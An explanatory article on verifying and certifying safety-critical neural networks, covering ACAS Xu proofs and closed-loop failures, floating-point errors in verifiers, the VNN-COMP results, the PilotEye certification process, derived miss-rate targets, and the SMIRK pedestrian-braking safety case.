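Each hidden unit calculates a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer and outputs that sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. This is a *rectified linear unit* (ReLU), and it is linear on either side of zero. If we know whether each unit is on (outputting its sum) or off (outputting zero), the network reduces to linear equations, which computers solve quickly.

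Suppose a network has one input *x* and two units, which calculate max(0, *x*) and max(0, −*x*), and its output is their sum. Checking two cases proves that the output never exceeds 1 for any of the infinitely many inputs between −1 and 1. If *x* is positive or zero, the output is *x*, which is at most 1. If *x* is negative, the output is −*x*, which is also at most 1.

With 300 units there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off, a number with 91 digits. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network. Their program, Reluplex, avoids most of the cases in practice:

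1. It combines the network's equations, the bounds of the input region and the opposite of the desired property into one problem. Any solution is an input that violates the property.
2. It adjusts the values until they satisfy the equations and bounds, using the simplex method, a standard procedure for linear problems. At this stage a unit's output may disagree with its input.
3. It repairs the units that disagree. If the same unit has needed five repairs, the program splits the problem into one case with the unit on and another with it off.
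4. It uses the known bounds to narrow the possible values of other units. After splits on about 10% of the units, this often settled all the others.
5. It discards a case when the bounds contradict each other. If no case is left, the property holds throughout the region.

Katz and colleagues first tried eight simple queries with a limit of four hours each. The best of five general-purpose solvers finished three of them, while Reluplex finished all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds.

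### One property in plain words, and the results for all ten

Property 3 is that the network must not output "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft. It covers intruders 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 3.4 degrees of straight ahead, and on a heading at least 177.6 degrees different from the aircraft's. The aircraft flies at 980 feet per second or more and the intruder at 960 or more. Reluplex searched this region for an input that gives "clear of conflict" the lowest score, which would make it the network's output. It found none in any of the 42 networks tested, after an average of 11 minutes and 1,240 splits per network.

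The formal property covers fewer cases than its English description. Relative headings run from −180 to 180 degrees, and the property includes only those from 177.6 to 180. An intruder at −179 degrees is also flying almost straight at the aircraft, but it lies outside the proof. There is no particular reason to think that the networks fail there, but an assessor who read only the English description would believe that the proof covered that case too.

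| Property | Networks proved | Networks with a violation | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 41 | 0 | 4 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 1 | 35 | 0 |
| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: no "clear of conflict" | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. Intruder ahead, flying the same way but slower: no "clear of conflict" | 42 | 0 | 0 |
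| 5, 6, 9 and 10. Correct advisory in one region, each for a single network | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In total, Reluplex proved 130 of the 171 combinations of property and network, found violations in 36 and ran out of time on five.

The 35 violations of property 2 came from a problem with the property. The networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away, and the researchers decided afterwards that this was acceptable. They may well be right, but a certification authority would want to know why the requirement had been written differently. The violation of property 8 was a real disagreement between the network and the table, which simulations had also shown. The researchers planned to remove it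 by retraining the network, and would then have to rerun its other proofs.

Property 7 covered the full range of all five inputs to its network, but Reluplex did not finish checking it. The region in property 3 is about one 40-millionth of that range by volume. The proofs therefore do not cover most situations an aircraft could meet, although many of those involve distant intruders and are probably harmless.

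### Why a safe answer does not make a safe flight

In property 3, the two aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more and are less than a second apart. In that time, a strong turn would move an aircraft sideways by only about 20 feet. The property is a sensible check on the network, but a first advisory to turn at this point would come too late.

Property 3 is an *open-loop* property, which concerns a single output from the network. Avoiding a collision is a *closed-loop* property, because the network produces an output every second, the aircraft turns, and its new position becomes the next input. Katz and colleagues left the closed-loop analysis for future work.

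Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the networks together with the motion of the aircraft. They assumed perfect sensors, immediate and exact turns, constant speeds and an intruder that flies straight. A system that fails under these easy conditions is unlikely to be safe in real ones.

They worked backwards from near-collisions, in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart at the same height. They divided all possible near-collisions into about 1.27 million groups. For each group, they calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier and kept only the positions in which the networks would have given the advice needed to reach that group. They repeated this step until no positions were left or the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's range. In the second case, they had found a route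 from a safe start to a near-collision. To make the number of positions finite, they rounded the positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the networks. They then replayed each dangerous encounter with the original networks, without rounding.

The first collisions appeared within a minute and recurred in the replay. In one, a slow aircraft began to turn as soon as a fast intruder came within range, but could not get out of the way. In another, the aircraft was already moving away from the path of an intruder behind it, and the system turned it back into that path. In a third, the advice changed from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the intruder's direction passed from −180 to 180 degrees. That is a tiny change in direction but a jump from one end of the input range to the other.

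The slow aircraft would probably have been hit with the original table too, because the system starts to act only at a fixed distance, so that encounter doesn't point to a fault in the compression. The encounter in which the aircraft turned back into danger is more troubling. Developers commonly judge collision-avoidance systems by how much they reduce near-collisions across many simulations, and a system can score well on that measure while causing a few collisions that would not otherwise have happened. The people in the other aircraft should have some say in whether that trade is acceptable.

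Simulation alone would have missed many of the cases. Bak and Tran also ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters at constant height, and each batch produced about 17 near-collisions on average. The aircraft never flew faster than 452 feet per second in these near-collisions, while the backward search found a near-collision at 882 feet per second. Encounters with changing height produced an average of 0.07 near-collisions per batch.

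Bak and Tran did prove the rounded system safe for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, and the proof took about 32 minutes. It applies to the networks only if the rounding stays in place during flight, which a manufacturer could arrange. It also checks for collisions only once per second, and at these speeds two aircraft can pass through the 500-foot zone between checks. Bak and Tran note that existing methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

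### How rounding errors can undo a proof

A proof about a network normally treats the network's calculations as exact, but computers round the result of each step. The verifier, Reluplex, also rounds its own calculations. Exact arithmetic would have made it at least ten times slower, so Katz and colleagues measured the accumulated error at intervals and reset the calculation when the error grew too large. They acknowledged that this increased confidence but did not guarantee a correct result.

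Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point errors can invalidate a verifier's guarantee. They tested image classifiers rather than ACAS Xu, and used a different verifier, MIPVerify. They darkened a picture until the verifier could only just certify that small changes to it would not alter its classification. They then used the verifier to find the permitted change that came closest to altering the classification, and randomly nudged the pixels by up to two ten-millionths. Some of the resulting pictures were classified differently, although the verifier had ruled this out. The five software implementations they tested rounded differently, so each needed its own search.

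Finding these pictures took a deliberate search, and ordinary sensor data would rarely come so close to the boundary. If no one is attacking the aircraft, rounding is probably a much smaller danger than the closed-loop failures. But people who rely on a proof have usually stopped testing for the cases it rules out. Jia and Rinard recommend that verifiers allow for the rounding in both programs, or that developers avoid the problem by using networks with whole-number arithmetic.

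### Keeping the table where the proof fails

In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (2021), Damour and colleagues proposed a hybrid design that uses the networks only where engineers can prove them adequate and keeps the original table for all other situations. The table is a *safety net*, a conventional component that takes over where the learned one is not good enough. Pagetti, a co-author, describes it as a backup for situations where the networks do not reproduce the table well.

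Engineers decide before the flight where the network is acceptable, so the design does not rely on the network to detect its own errors. An assessor also has a clear basis for checking the design, because the table is the reference and each part of the input range either has a proof or uses the table. *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* builds similar structured safety arguments for ACAS Xu, in preparation for an aviation standard on machine learning.

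The design must store part of the table for each region without a proof, so a network that is hard to verify saves less memory even if all its answers are correct. The design also inherits any mistakes in the table. If the original policy can lead a slow aircraft into a collision, a perfect copy will do the same, and only a closed-loop analysis would reveal it. Few learned components have a table to fall back on; engineers use a network to find pedestrians, for example, because nobody could calculate the right answer for every picture in advance.

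### What verifiers could handle in 2026

Researchers have compared verification programs every year since 2020 in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round, which still included ACAS Xu as a test, with 186 combinations of property and network. The original proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each combination.

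The winning program, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Like Reluplex, it splits problems into cases, but it first calculates bounds for whole layers at once on a graphics processor, which often makes splitting unnecessary. The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million, about 10,000 times as many as in one ACAS Xu network. Parameter counts alone exaggerate the progress. Some of the 18 problems for the largest network, an image classifier, changed only a single pixel. The two vision transformers, a more modern design, had fewer than 80,000 parameters each because the organisers of that test had shrunk them to make verification feasible.

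Training a network to be easier to verify helps, but many pictures still lack a proof. One such network in the competition correctly classified 83.5% of a standard set of small pictures, but α,β-CROWN could prove for only 66.0% of the set that the answer would stay correct if each pixel changed by up to two of its 255 brightness steps. A network trained for changes of up to eight steps classified 57.2% correctly and had proofs covering changes of that size for 35.5%.

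The verifiers' answers are also sometimes wrong. A claim that no violation exists is hard to check, whereas anyone can check a claimed violation by running the network on the input. Five of the 13 programs had no incorrect or unsupported answers on record and the winner had one, while two others had 58 and 94. The five included the runner-up, Vibecheck, although its developers had an AI coding assistant write it in two months. The organisers no longer accept a counterexample as evidence against another program's claim that no violation exists if it violates the property only within a margin for rounding. In the longer term, they want each program to supply a proof that a separate checker can confirm.

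The main obstacle to verifying camera networks is stating the property to be proved, and faster verifiers will not remove it. ACAS Xu's inputs are physical quantities, so "the intruder is directly ahead" can be written as a few inequalities. A camera network receives thousands of brightness values, and nobody knows how to define "there is a pedestrian in this image" in those terms. Such a definition would itself be a pedestrian detector, so there would be no need to train one.

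Most image tests in VNN-COMP avoid the problem by starting from a picture with a known correct answer. The verifier then checks whether the network still gives that answer after small changes to the pixels. One test fairly close to pedestrian detection uses a reduced version of YOLO, a network that draws boxes around objects. It requires at least one box to keep identifying the same object after the changes. A proof covers only pictures almost identical to the original. It does not cover a pedestrian who takes a step or turns sideways, because those movements change the pixels far more.

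Another test replaces the camera with a second network that generates pictures from the distance to a vehicle ahead and four numbers that vary the surroundings. The network under test estimates the distance from the generated picture, and the verifier checks that the estimate stays close to the distance given to the generator. Because numbers describe what the picture shows, engineers can use them to state the property to be proved. But the proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce, and engineers still need tests with real cameras to find out how closely those pictures resemble the road.

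## PilotEye: certifying a neural network that detects air traffic

PilotEye is a camera system that warns the pilots of light aircraft about other traffic. The Swiss company Daedalean developed it with the US avionics maker Avidyne. Electronic traffic displays show only aircraft that transmit their position, so pilots must look out of the window to spot everything else. Avidyne's *PilotEye A.I. Vision System* (2023) presents the product as an additional way to spot drones, birds and aircraft without a transmitter. Glider pilots who fly without one therefore have a stake in how well PilotEye works, although most of them will never have heard of it.

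PilotEye works from camera images, so its developers cannot rely on the kind of proof that researchers attempted for ACAS Xu. They have had to agree with two regulators, the FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), on other kinds of evidence.

### Certification status

In December 2021, Daedalean applied for a supplemental type certificate, which approves a modification to an existing aircraft model. *Robust & Safe*, a roadmap on the company's website, gives 2023 as the year of certification and C as the design assurance level, the level for failures classed as major. In April 2022, the FAA issued an issue paper and EASA a certification review item. Regulators use these documents to settle how an applicant can show compliance when existing rules do not cover a new technology.

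The target date then slipped repeatedly. In May 2023, *The AI co-pilots set to feature on general aviation aircraft first* (Hughes, 2023) reported that Avidyne was still aiming for that year. *Machine Learning Advances Toward Certification For Cockpit Use* (Warwick) gave a later target of year-end or early 2025. By August 2025 the target was the end of 2025, according to *Inside Daedalean's push to certify machine learning avionics for the eVTOL era* (Scerri, 2025), an interview with Daedalean's chief executive, Bas Gouverneur. Two months later, *Daedalean PilotEye*, in the magazine of the US pilots' association AOPA, reported that the product had passed two of its four audits and that no safety-critical AI had yet been certified in civil aviation.

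The drone maker Destinus completed its purchase of Daedalean in January 2026 and promised to continue the civil work alongside defence projects (Destinus, 2026). Neither company appears to have announced a certificate for PilotEye by October 2026, although the original target was 2023.

Other avionics that use machine learning do not seem to be closer to certification than PilotEye. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expected the first European approval of an AI system to go to one that warns of runway overruns. EASA certified a runway overrun warning system for Embraer's E2 jets in July 2026, but Asian Aviation's *Embraer E2 jets win EASA certification for ROAAS safety tech* (2026) describes it as energy-based and does not mention machine learning.

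In the United States, Collins Aerospace has a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) reports that Collins and the FAA have agreed on how the company can show compliance. The agreement concerns evidence and is not a certificate. The network is at level D, one level below PilotEye.

### Why DO-178C does not fit a trained network

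Aircraft makers develop airborne software under DO-178C, known in Europe as ED-12C. Engineers break the system's requirements down into detailed ones, then trace each line of code to a requirement and each requirement to a test. They also measure *structural coverage*, the share of the code that the tests run. If the tests cover every requirement but never run lines 40 to 45, then a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the program contains code nobody asked for. At level C, the tests have to run every statement.

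This check becomes meaningless for a neural network. The code multiplies numbers by weights, adds them up and repeats, so one picture of an empty sky runs practically all of it. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that a single test case can reach 100% coverage, which does not show whether the network can detect a glider. The network's behaviour depends on its weights, but Cofer (2023) pointed out in conference slides that no layer, neuron, weight or line of code represents a design choice that engineers could trace to a specific requirement.

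*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) explains that DO-178C also deliberately avoids failure probabilities. A trained detector makes errors even without bugs, so the safety assessment needs a figure for its error rate.

In Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*, an industry speaker named Ford argued that this does not call for a new kind of assurance, and that engineers should verify a function by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whether or not it contains a neural network. That is reasonable for behaviour that engineers have thought to test, but a trained network has no equivalent of structural coverage, which is meant to reveal behaviour they did not think to test.

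### Learning assurance, step by step

EASA and Daedalean developed an alternative in two joint projects. The first, on landing guidance, produced a report in 2020 that introduced a W-shaped development process. According to EASA, it was a first major step towards defining *learning assurance*. The second used traffic detection as its example and ended in 2021. EASA's *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* confirms that the agency used findings from both in its first guidance on machine learning.

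A company that wanted a certificate therefore helped develop the criteria for it. Regulators often learn from the first applicant, and few others had relevant experience, but it would be reassuring to see the criteria applied to a product from a company that did not help write them.

Learning assurance is planned, systematic work to show, with adequate confidence, that the developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The resulting model must meet its requirements, work on new inputs and tolerate disturbances. The first V of the W runs from requirements through data and training to a verified model, and the second runs from that model through implementation to a verified system. For a traffic detector, the steps would be roughly as follows.

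1. The engineers define the operational design domain, including light, weather, terrain and the size and distance of the traffic. AOPA reports that PilotEye tolerates some dirt, fog and rain on the lens but performs worse as visibility falls, so the definition has to state where acceptable performance ends.
2. They write requirements for the data, covering completeness, accuracy and correct labels, and check the data against them. Daedalean divided the world into regions and collected pictures on flights across Europe and the United States, over landscapes from deserts to mountains.
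3. They divide the data into three sets. They train the network on one, use the second to choose between versions, and put the third aside for testing. They record which data and settings produced each version.
4. They verify the trained model on the test set, including its response to small disturbances and unusual conditions, and then freeze it.
5. They transfer the frozen model to the aircraft's computer. Training usually takes place on much more powerful machines with different software, so they have to show that the transfer has not made the model worse.
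6. They verify the complete system against the requirements from which they started.

DO-178C still applies to the software in step 5. The process also requires explanations for engineers and investigators, who need to find out why the network gave a wrong answer, and for pilots, who need enough information to act on a warning. If engineers cannot fully explain the network, EASA expects additional protections.

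The test set loses its value if the developers use it more than once or twice. If they see that the network misses gliders over forests, adjust the training and test again on the same pictures, after several rounds they will have selected a network that suits those pictures, even though it never trained on them. Neighbouring frames from one flight are also almost identical, so the developers have to keep each flight within a single set. Gouverneur told Scerri that Daedalean verifies its algorithm on a separate set of data and then locks the algorithm.

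mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on EASA's latest concept paper, reports that the agency treats the operational domain as a "proxy" for traceability. An assessor cannot trace an output to a rule, but can check whether it occurred under conditions for which the developers have evidence. This is a much weaker link. A traced line of code shows why the program behaves as it does, while the domain only shows where the test results apply.

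### From a safety objective to a permitted miss rate

Learning assurance requires a performance target but does not explain how to derive one. Pai, who works at NASA's Ames Research Center, derived one for a simpler system than PilotEye. That system uses a camera on a taxiing aircraft to detect "No Entry" signs and warns the crew when the aircraft approaches a restricted area. It can also apply the brakes, but the calculation covers only the warning. The derivation has four steps before it uses any probability theory.

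1. A missing warning counts as a minor failure, because pilots should see the sign themselves and need the warning only if they are distracted. The limit for minor failures is 1 in 1,000 flight hours.
2. A fault tree divides the permitted failures among the parts of the system. It allows the network's missed signs a probability of 4 in 10,000 per flight.
3. An average flight lasts four hours and passes two No Entry signs, so the limit for each sign is 2 in 10,000.
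4. The system examines 12 successive images and confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six. It therefore misses the sign if the network fails on seven or more.

If the network misses the sign in each image with probability *p*, independently of the other images, the number of misses follows a binomial distribution:

P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, *i*) × *p*^*i* × (1 − *p*)^(12 − *i*), for *i* from 7 to 12

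Here C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images out of 12. For *p* = 0.1, the first term is 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or about 4.7 in 100,000, and the other five bring the total to 5.0 in 100,000, a quarter of the limit of 2 in 10,000. The total reaches that limit when *p* is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin, so the network is allowed to miss the sign in one image out of ten.

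An earlier study of the same system by Dmitriev and colleagues (2024) required only five detections, used the Poisson distribution instead, and permitted a miss rate of 19%. By the binomial formula, a network with that miss rate would miss about 4 signs in 10,000, which is twice the limit.

The 12 images depend on the assumption that a pilot reacts within three seconds. The camera must detect signs from 85 metres away, and the aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, or 15.4 metres per second. At that speed, it travels 46 metres while the pilot reacts and another 20 under hard braking. This leaves 19 metres, or about 1.2 seconds, for the network to find the sign. If the pilot takes 4.2 seconds to react, no time is left. Boeing also allowed three seconds for pilots to react in the 737 MAX.

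### Why independent errors matter

Multiplying probabilities this way is valid only if a miss in one image does not make a miss in the next more likely. Pai acknowledges that successive images are not independent. They show the same sign in the same light about a tenth of a second apart, and the network always gives the same answer to the same image. If snow covers half the sign, the network may well miss it in all 12.

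Pai defends the assumption because, he says, it serves only to set the requirements. Developers must then verify the system on realistic image sequences, without assuming independence. His claim that requirements based on random errors meet the safety objective by construction is too strong. Suppose a network cannot recognise 1% of signs at all and misses 9% of the images of the others. Its overall miss rate is 9.9%, so it meets the requirement for single images. But it misses at least 1% of signs, which is 50 times the limit.

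Pai's list of requirements also includes the original limit of 2 in 10,000 for the complete detector, and this network would fail a test against that limit. By the 3/*p* rule, such a test needs about 15,000 approaches without a missed sign, with enough variety in signs, airports and weather to represent real use. The figure for single images is a useful target during training, but the safety claim has to be based on the test of complete approaches. The same applies to a traffic detector, which could miss a white glider in front of a pale cloud in one frame after another.

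The calculation makes other favourable assumptions: the camera works and is correctly calibrated, no data are lost or corrupted on the way to the network, and nothing else at the airport looks like a No Entry sign. Pai leaves out false alarms and says that this makes the current requirements more optimistic than they should be. The miss rate also has to stay constant, so the conditions in use must not drift from those in the tests.

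### Generalisation bounds

Suppose the developers measure a miss rate of 10% on their test pictures. EASA's guidance asks them for a *generalisation bound*, a limit on how far the true rate could be from the measured one. Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, which gives the number *n* of independent samples needed to keep the difference within *ε*, except with probability *δ*:

*n* ≥ ln(2/*δ*) / (2*ε*²)

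He chooses *δ* = 0.001 and *ε* = 0.012, half the distance between the required 10% and the maximum of 12.4%, which requires 26,393 independent samples. If the tester photographs each approach 12 times, that many images come from about 2,200 approaches, but they count for far fewer independent samples because images from the same approach are so similar.

Hoeffding's inequality holds for any distribution of errors, so it has to allow for the worst one, and Pai calls the result pessimistic. If the true miss rate is close to 10%, a normal approximation gives about 6,800 samples for the same margin and confidence. Either sample size is practical for a well-funded company.

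Bounds from the training data are far looser. The formula above assumes that the developers fixed the network before it met the samples. Training violates this assumption, because it searches through an enormous number of possible networks for one that fits those particular pictures. The simplest valid bound therefore has to hold for all *N* possible networks at once, which changes ln(2/*δ*) to ln(2*N*/*δ*). (Pai suggests that his formula can also determine the size of the training set, but it has no term for *N*, so strictly it applies only to test data.)

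A network with a million parameters, each stored in 32 bits, has an *N* of 2 to the power of 32 million. This *N* is so large that, even with a million independent training pictures, the formula guarantees only that the true error rate is within 333 percentage points of the measured one. Error rates cannot exceed 100%, so this guarantee rules nothing out. Researchers have obtained meaningful bounds for some networks by taking account of how training works, but these bounds are usually still well above the error rates measured in tests.

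In practice, the useful bound comes from the test set, which is another reason to keep it independent. Like the 3/*p* rule, this bound applies only while real inputs resemble the test pictures. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the EASA research project MLEAP is looking for practical ways to meet the requirement.

### The rules in late 2026

EASA sorts AI systems into three levels by how much they leave to people. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems can decide or act automatically under human oversight, and Level 3 systems operate with little or no human intervention in real time. PilotEye fits Level 1 because it only supplies information.

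In November 2025, EASA published its first proposed AI regulation for aviation, NPA 2025-07, in response to the EU's AI Act. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and systems that learn from data, with or without labelled examples. Comments closed in March 2026, and AVweb reported in September that EASA had yet to publish its responses. EASA plans a second proposal to apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. Until then, it handles applications such as PilotEye through special conditions based on its concept papers.

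EASA's latest concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 of June 2026, goes further than the proposed regulation by adding Level 3, as well as symbolic AI (which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge) and *reinforcement learning* (in which a system learns by trial and reward). EASA opened the paper for ten weeks of consultation. The mefby post also describes a proposal to lower the required assurance level by one step if a system makes flying safer overall, though never for the most catastrophic failures. The idea suits a product like PilotEye, which adds protection where pilots now rely only on their own eyes. But to show a net benefit, the developer would need to know whether pilots look out of the window less once they have the system.

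The FAA is proceeding case by case. In its 2024 roadmap, it keeps existing processes wherever they work and recommends starting with low-criticality functions, which is why Collins chose a level D function. For each system, the FAA wants requirements and evidence on the finished model, including its expected error, its sensitivity to small input changes and how completely the data cover the possible inputs. The agency also funds research on alternatives. Paul, Prince and colleagues tested one that uses structured arguments about the properties the finished system must have. They applied it to an AI system for aligning an aircraft with a runway.

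European and American engineers have been writing a joint standard that would give manufacturers a common process, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. They had planned to publish it in mid-2026, but *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, a page from the European standards group EUROCAE, still lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. The FAA has objected that the draft concentrates on the development process rather than the finished model.

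The 3/*p* rule helps show the limits of the FAA's preference. For a minor failure, 3,000 failure-free hours of testing the finished model could support the claim. For a major failure, it would take 300,000 hours, or ten years for a fleet of 100 light aircraft each flying 300 hours a year, though recorded flights and simulation can shorten this if they are realistic enough. Testing alone cannot support the claims for the two higher classes, and there is no accepted way to make up the difference with evidence about how the developers trained the network.

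The first edition of ED-324 will therefore cover only levels C and D, and EASA will not accept learned components at levels A or B at first. Daedalean's roadmap had included level B by 2024, for an emergency system that would land the aircraft by itself.

Both regulators also exclude from their first approvals any network that continues to learn in flight. EASA initially accepts only supervised learning that takes place before use, and the FAA is starting with what it calls "learned" systems rather than "learning" ones. PilotEye's network is fixed for this reason. Daedalean can retrain it on the ground with pictures from new flights, but must test and validate the new version before mechanics install it.

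## SMIRK: a complete safety case for pedestrian emergency braking

SMIRK is a research system that automatically brakes a car when it is about to hit a pedestrian. A group of Swedish research institutes and engineering companies built it and published the software, the pictures used for training and testing, and a complete safety case for the learned pedestrian detector. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, believe it is the first fully open safety case for a component of this kind. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, and its developers warn against installing it in a real car. The safety case is useful because outsiders can check every step of the argument against the data, and one of the published results needs more attention than it received.

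### How SMIRK decides to brake

The simulated car has a radar and a forward-facing camera. SMIRK uses them in five steps:

1. The radar detects an object, and the software calculates the time to collision if car and object keep their present speed and direction. If this is less than four seconds, SMIRK continues.
2. YOLOv5, a version of the YOLO network, looks for a pedestrian in the camera picture and draws a box around any it finds. It has about 7.5 million parameters, nearly 600 times as many as one ACAS Xu network.
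3. An *out-of-distribution monitor* checks whether the contents of the box resemble the training data. The monitor is an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses a picture and then tries to reconstruct it. It reconstructs familiar things well and unfamiliar things badly, so a large error marks the object as an anomaly.
4. A few hand-written rules reject impossible detections, such as a flying pedestrian.
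5. If nothing has rejected the detection, SMIRK applies the brakes fully.

The monitor is meant to prevent *ghost braking*, an emergency stop for something that is not a pedestrian. It was unreliable at close range, so the developers use it only for objects at least 10 metres away. Once the monitor rejects an object, SMIRK ignores that object for the rest of the encounter.

The operational design domain is very narrow. It covers a single-lane country road in clear daylight, with no other traffic, a top speed of 70 km/h, and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at constant speed.

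### How the car standards divide the work

If the camera cable breaks, the resulting hazard falls under ISO 26262. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe it is, how often the situation arises and whether the driver can still control it. These ratings set the integrity level.

ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers dangers that arise even though every part works, such as when the network does not recognise a person in an unusual coat. Developers look for conditions that could trigger dangerous behaviour, test the ones they know, then search for unknown ones until they judge the remaining risk small enough. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse but excludes deliberate attacks.

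ISO/PAS 8800:2024 deals with the AI itself. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, list its main subjects as the hazards of AI behaviour, the quality and coverage of training and test data, and monitoring in use. In the example of the coat, ISO 21448 leads the team to ask whether the car copes with unusual clothing, and ISO/PAS 8800 tells them what to do about the pictures. (UL 4600, a separate standard, covers safety cases for vehicles that drive themselves.)

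SMIRK predates ISO/PAS 8800, and its developers worked with ISO 21448 while it was still a candidate standard. These standards leave each company to decide how to collect the evidence and argue that it is enough. The developers used AMLAS, a method from the University of York, to do this.

### The six stages of AMLAS

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a six-stage development process and templates for the safety argument. In the version used for SMIRK, the process produces 34 documents, data sets and other items. It is meant mainly for supervised learning that ends before the system is used, although a hospital project has applied it to reinforcement learning.

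The first stage, scoping, connects the learned component to the hazards of the whole system. SMIRK's top requirement is to start emergency braking if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. A workshop identified two hazards, missed pedestrians and ghost braking (braking when no such collision is imminent). Both can kill, but the driver can still brake for a missed pedestrian and can do nothing to counteract ghost braking. The most obvious victim of ghost braking is someone in a car behind, but the operational domain excludes following cars. The developers also assumed, without testing, that drivers would brake in time when SMIRK missed a pedestrian, the same kind of assumption that Boeing made about pilots.

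**Safety requirements.** The team derived two requirements for the detector from the two hazards. The detector must identify pedestrians whenever the time to collision is below four seconds, and it must reject objects that do not resemble the training data. The team then added numerical limits and four robustness requirements. Reviewers from the partner organisations read the specification individually and then compared their findings. Their review led to two of the robustness requirements, which are that the detector must identify pedestrians whatever their size and whatever their appearance.

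The numerical limits have a weak basis. The 93% accuracy target came from a worked example in the AMLAS guidance, and the developers checked that it was suitable for SMIRK. Pai started from a tolerable number of failures per flight hour and calculated what the network could miss. Nobody did that for SMIRK, so the accident rate of a detector that meets the limits is unknown. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) lists the choice of precise metrics among the open questions for AMLAS.

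The data must be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. One specific requirement is that the pictures include every type of pedestrian in the operational domain. The developers took these types from the simulator's catalogue of eight characters: six adults in casual or business clothes, a boy and a male road worker. Each character went through the same 616 scenarios, which varied in speed, direction and distance. Men make up 50% of the characters, women 37.5% and children 12.5%. In Sweden, the same groups account for 57%, 31% and 12% of pedestrian deaths.

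This evidence is complete only for the catalogue, which contains no girls and no women in work clothes. The requirements do not cover people sitting or lying on the road.

The developers gave each data set its own characters. They trained the network on two men and a woman in casual or business clothes, and used another man and woman for internal tests. They kept a third woman, a boy and a road worker for the final verification.

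**Learning.** The fourth stage covers training and the developers' own tests. The developers set the network's confidence threshold at 0.448 to keep false detections below the limit of 0.1% per image. On 139,526 new images, the rate within 80 metres was 0.42%, about four times the limit. Adding the monitor reduced it to 0.012%, so SMIRK meets this requirement only with the monitor.

Engineers who had not helped develop the network then tested it on the 208,884 pictures held back to verify it. They concluded that SMIRK met all its requirements.

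| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | Detector with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The first two rows give shares of all images, including those without a pedestrian. The estimated position also had to be within 50 centimetres of the true position, and the largest error was 12.8 centimetres.

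The developers counted a detection as correct only if the overlap between the network's box and the true box was at least half of the total area the two boxes covered. A box that is too loose around a real child therefore counts as a false detection, even though braking would be right.

The last row of the table contains a discrepancy. The written requirement is that 99% of sequences must have no more than one miss, which allows 1% to fail. The results use a limit of 3%. One of the two figures may be a misprint, but the difference matters because SMIRK's failure rate is 2.3%, which meets the 3% limit but not the 1% limit.

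The last stage, deployment, tests the detector as part of the complete system. Combining the possible positions, speeds, directions and characters gives 2,430 scenarios with pedestrians. The developers selected 25 that together include every pair of values at least once, added 13 with cones, cubes and other simple shapes, and repeated the set with small random changes. SMIRK never braked for a shape. In all 25 pedestrian scenarios, it started braking as soon as the radar reported a time to collision below four seconds. Processing an image took at most 52 milliseconds, within the limit of 100.

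The car hit the pedestrian in two of the 25 cases. In one, it slowed from 11 metres per second to about 3. In the other, a pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards the car, which approached at 16 metres per second and hit them at 15.99. Both count as passes because the requirement is to start braking, not to avoid injury. The second result is odd because even half a second of full braking should remove several metres per second. A late radar report could explain it, but the test would not reveal this because Borg and colleagues measured the delay from when the radar reported.

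### The road worker

The monitor solved the problem of false detections but made SMIRK miss many more pedestrians. Within 50 metres, the detector missed a pedestrian in 165 images without the monitor and in 2,927 images with it.

Almost all of the increase came from one character.

| Character in the verification data | Missed images, detector alone | Missed images, with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Woman in business clothes | 74 | 87 |
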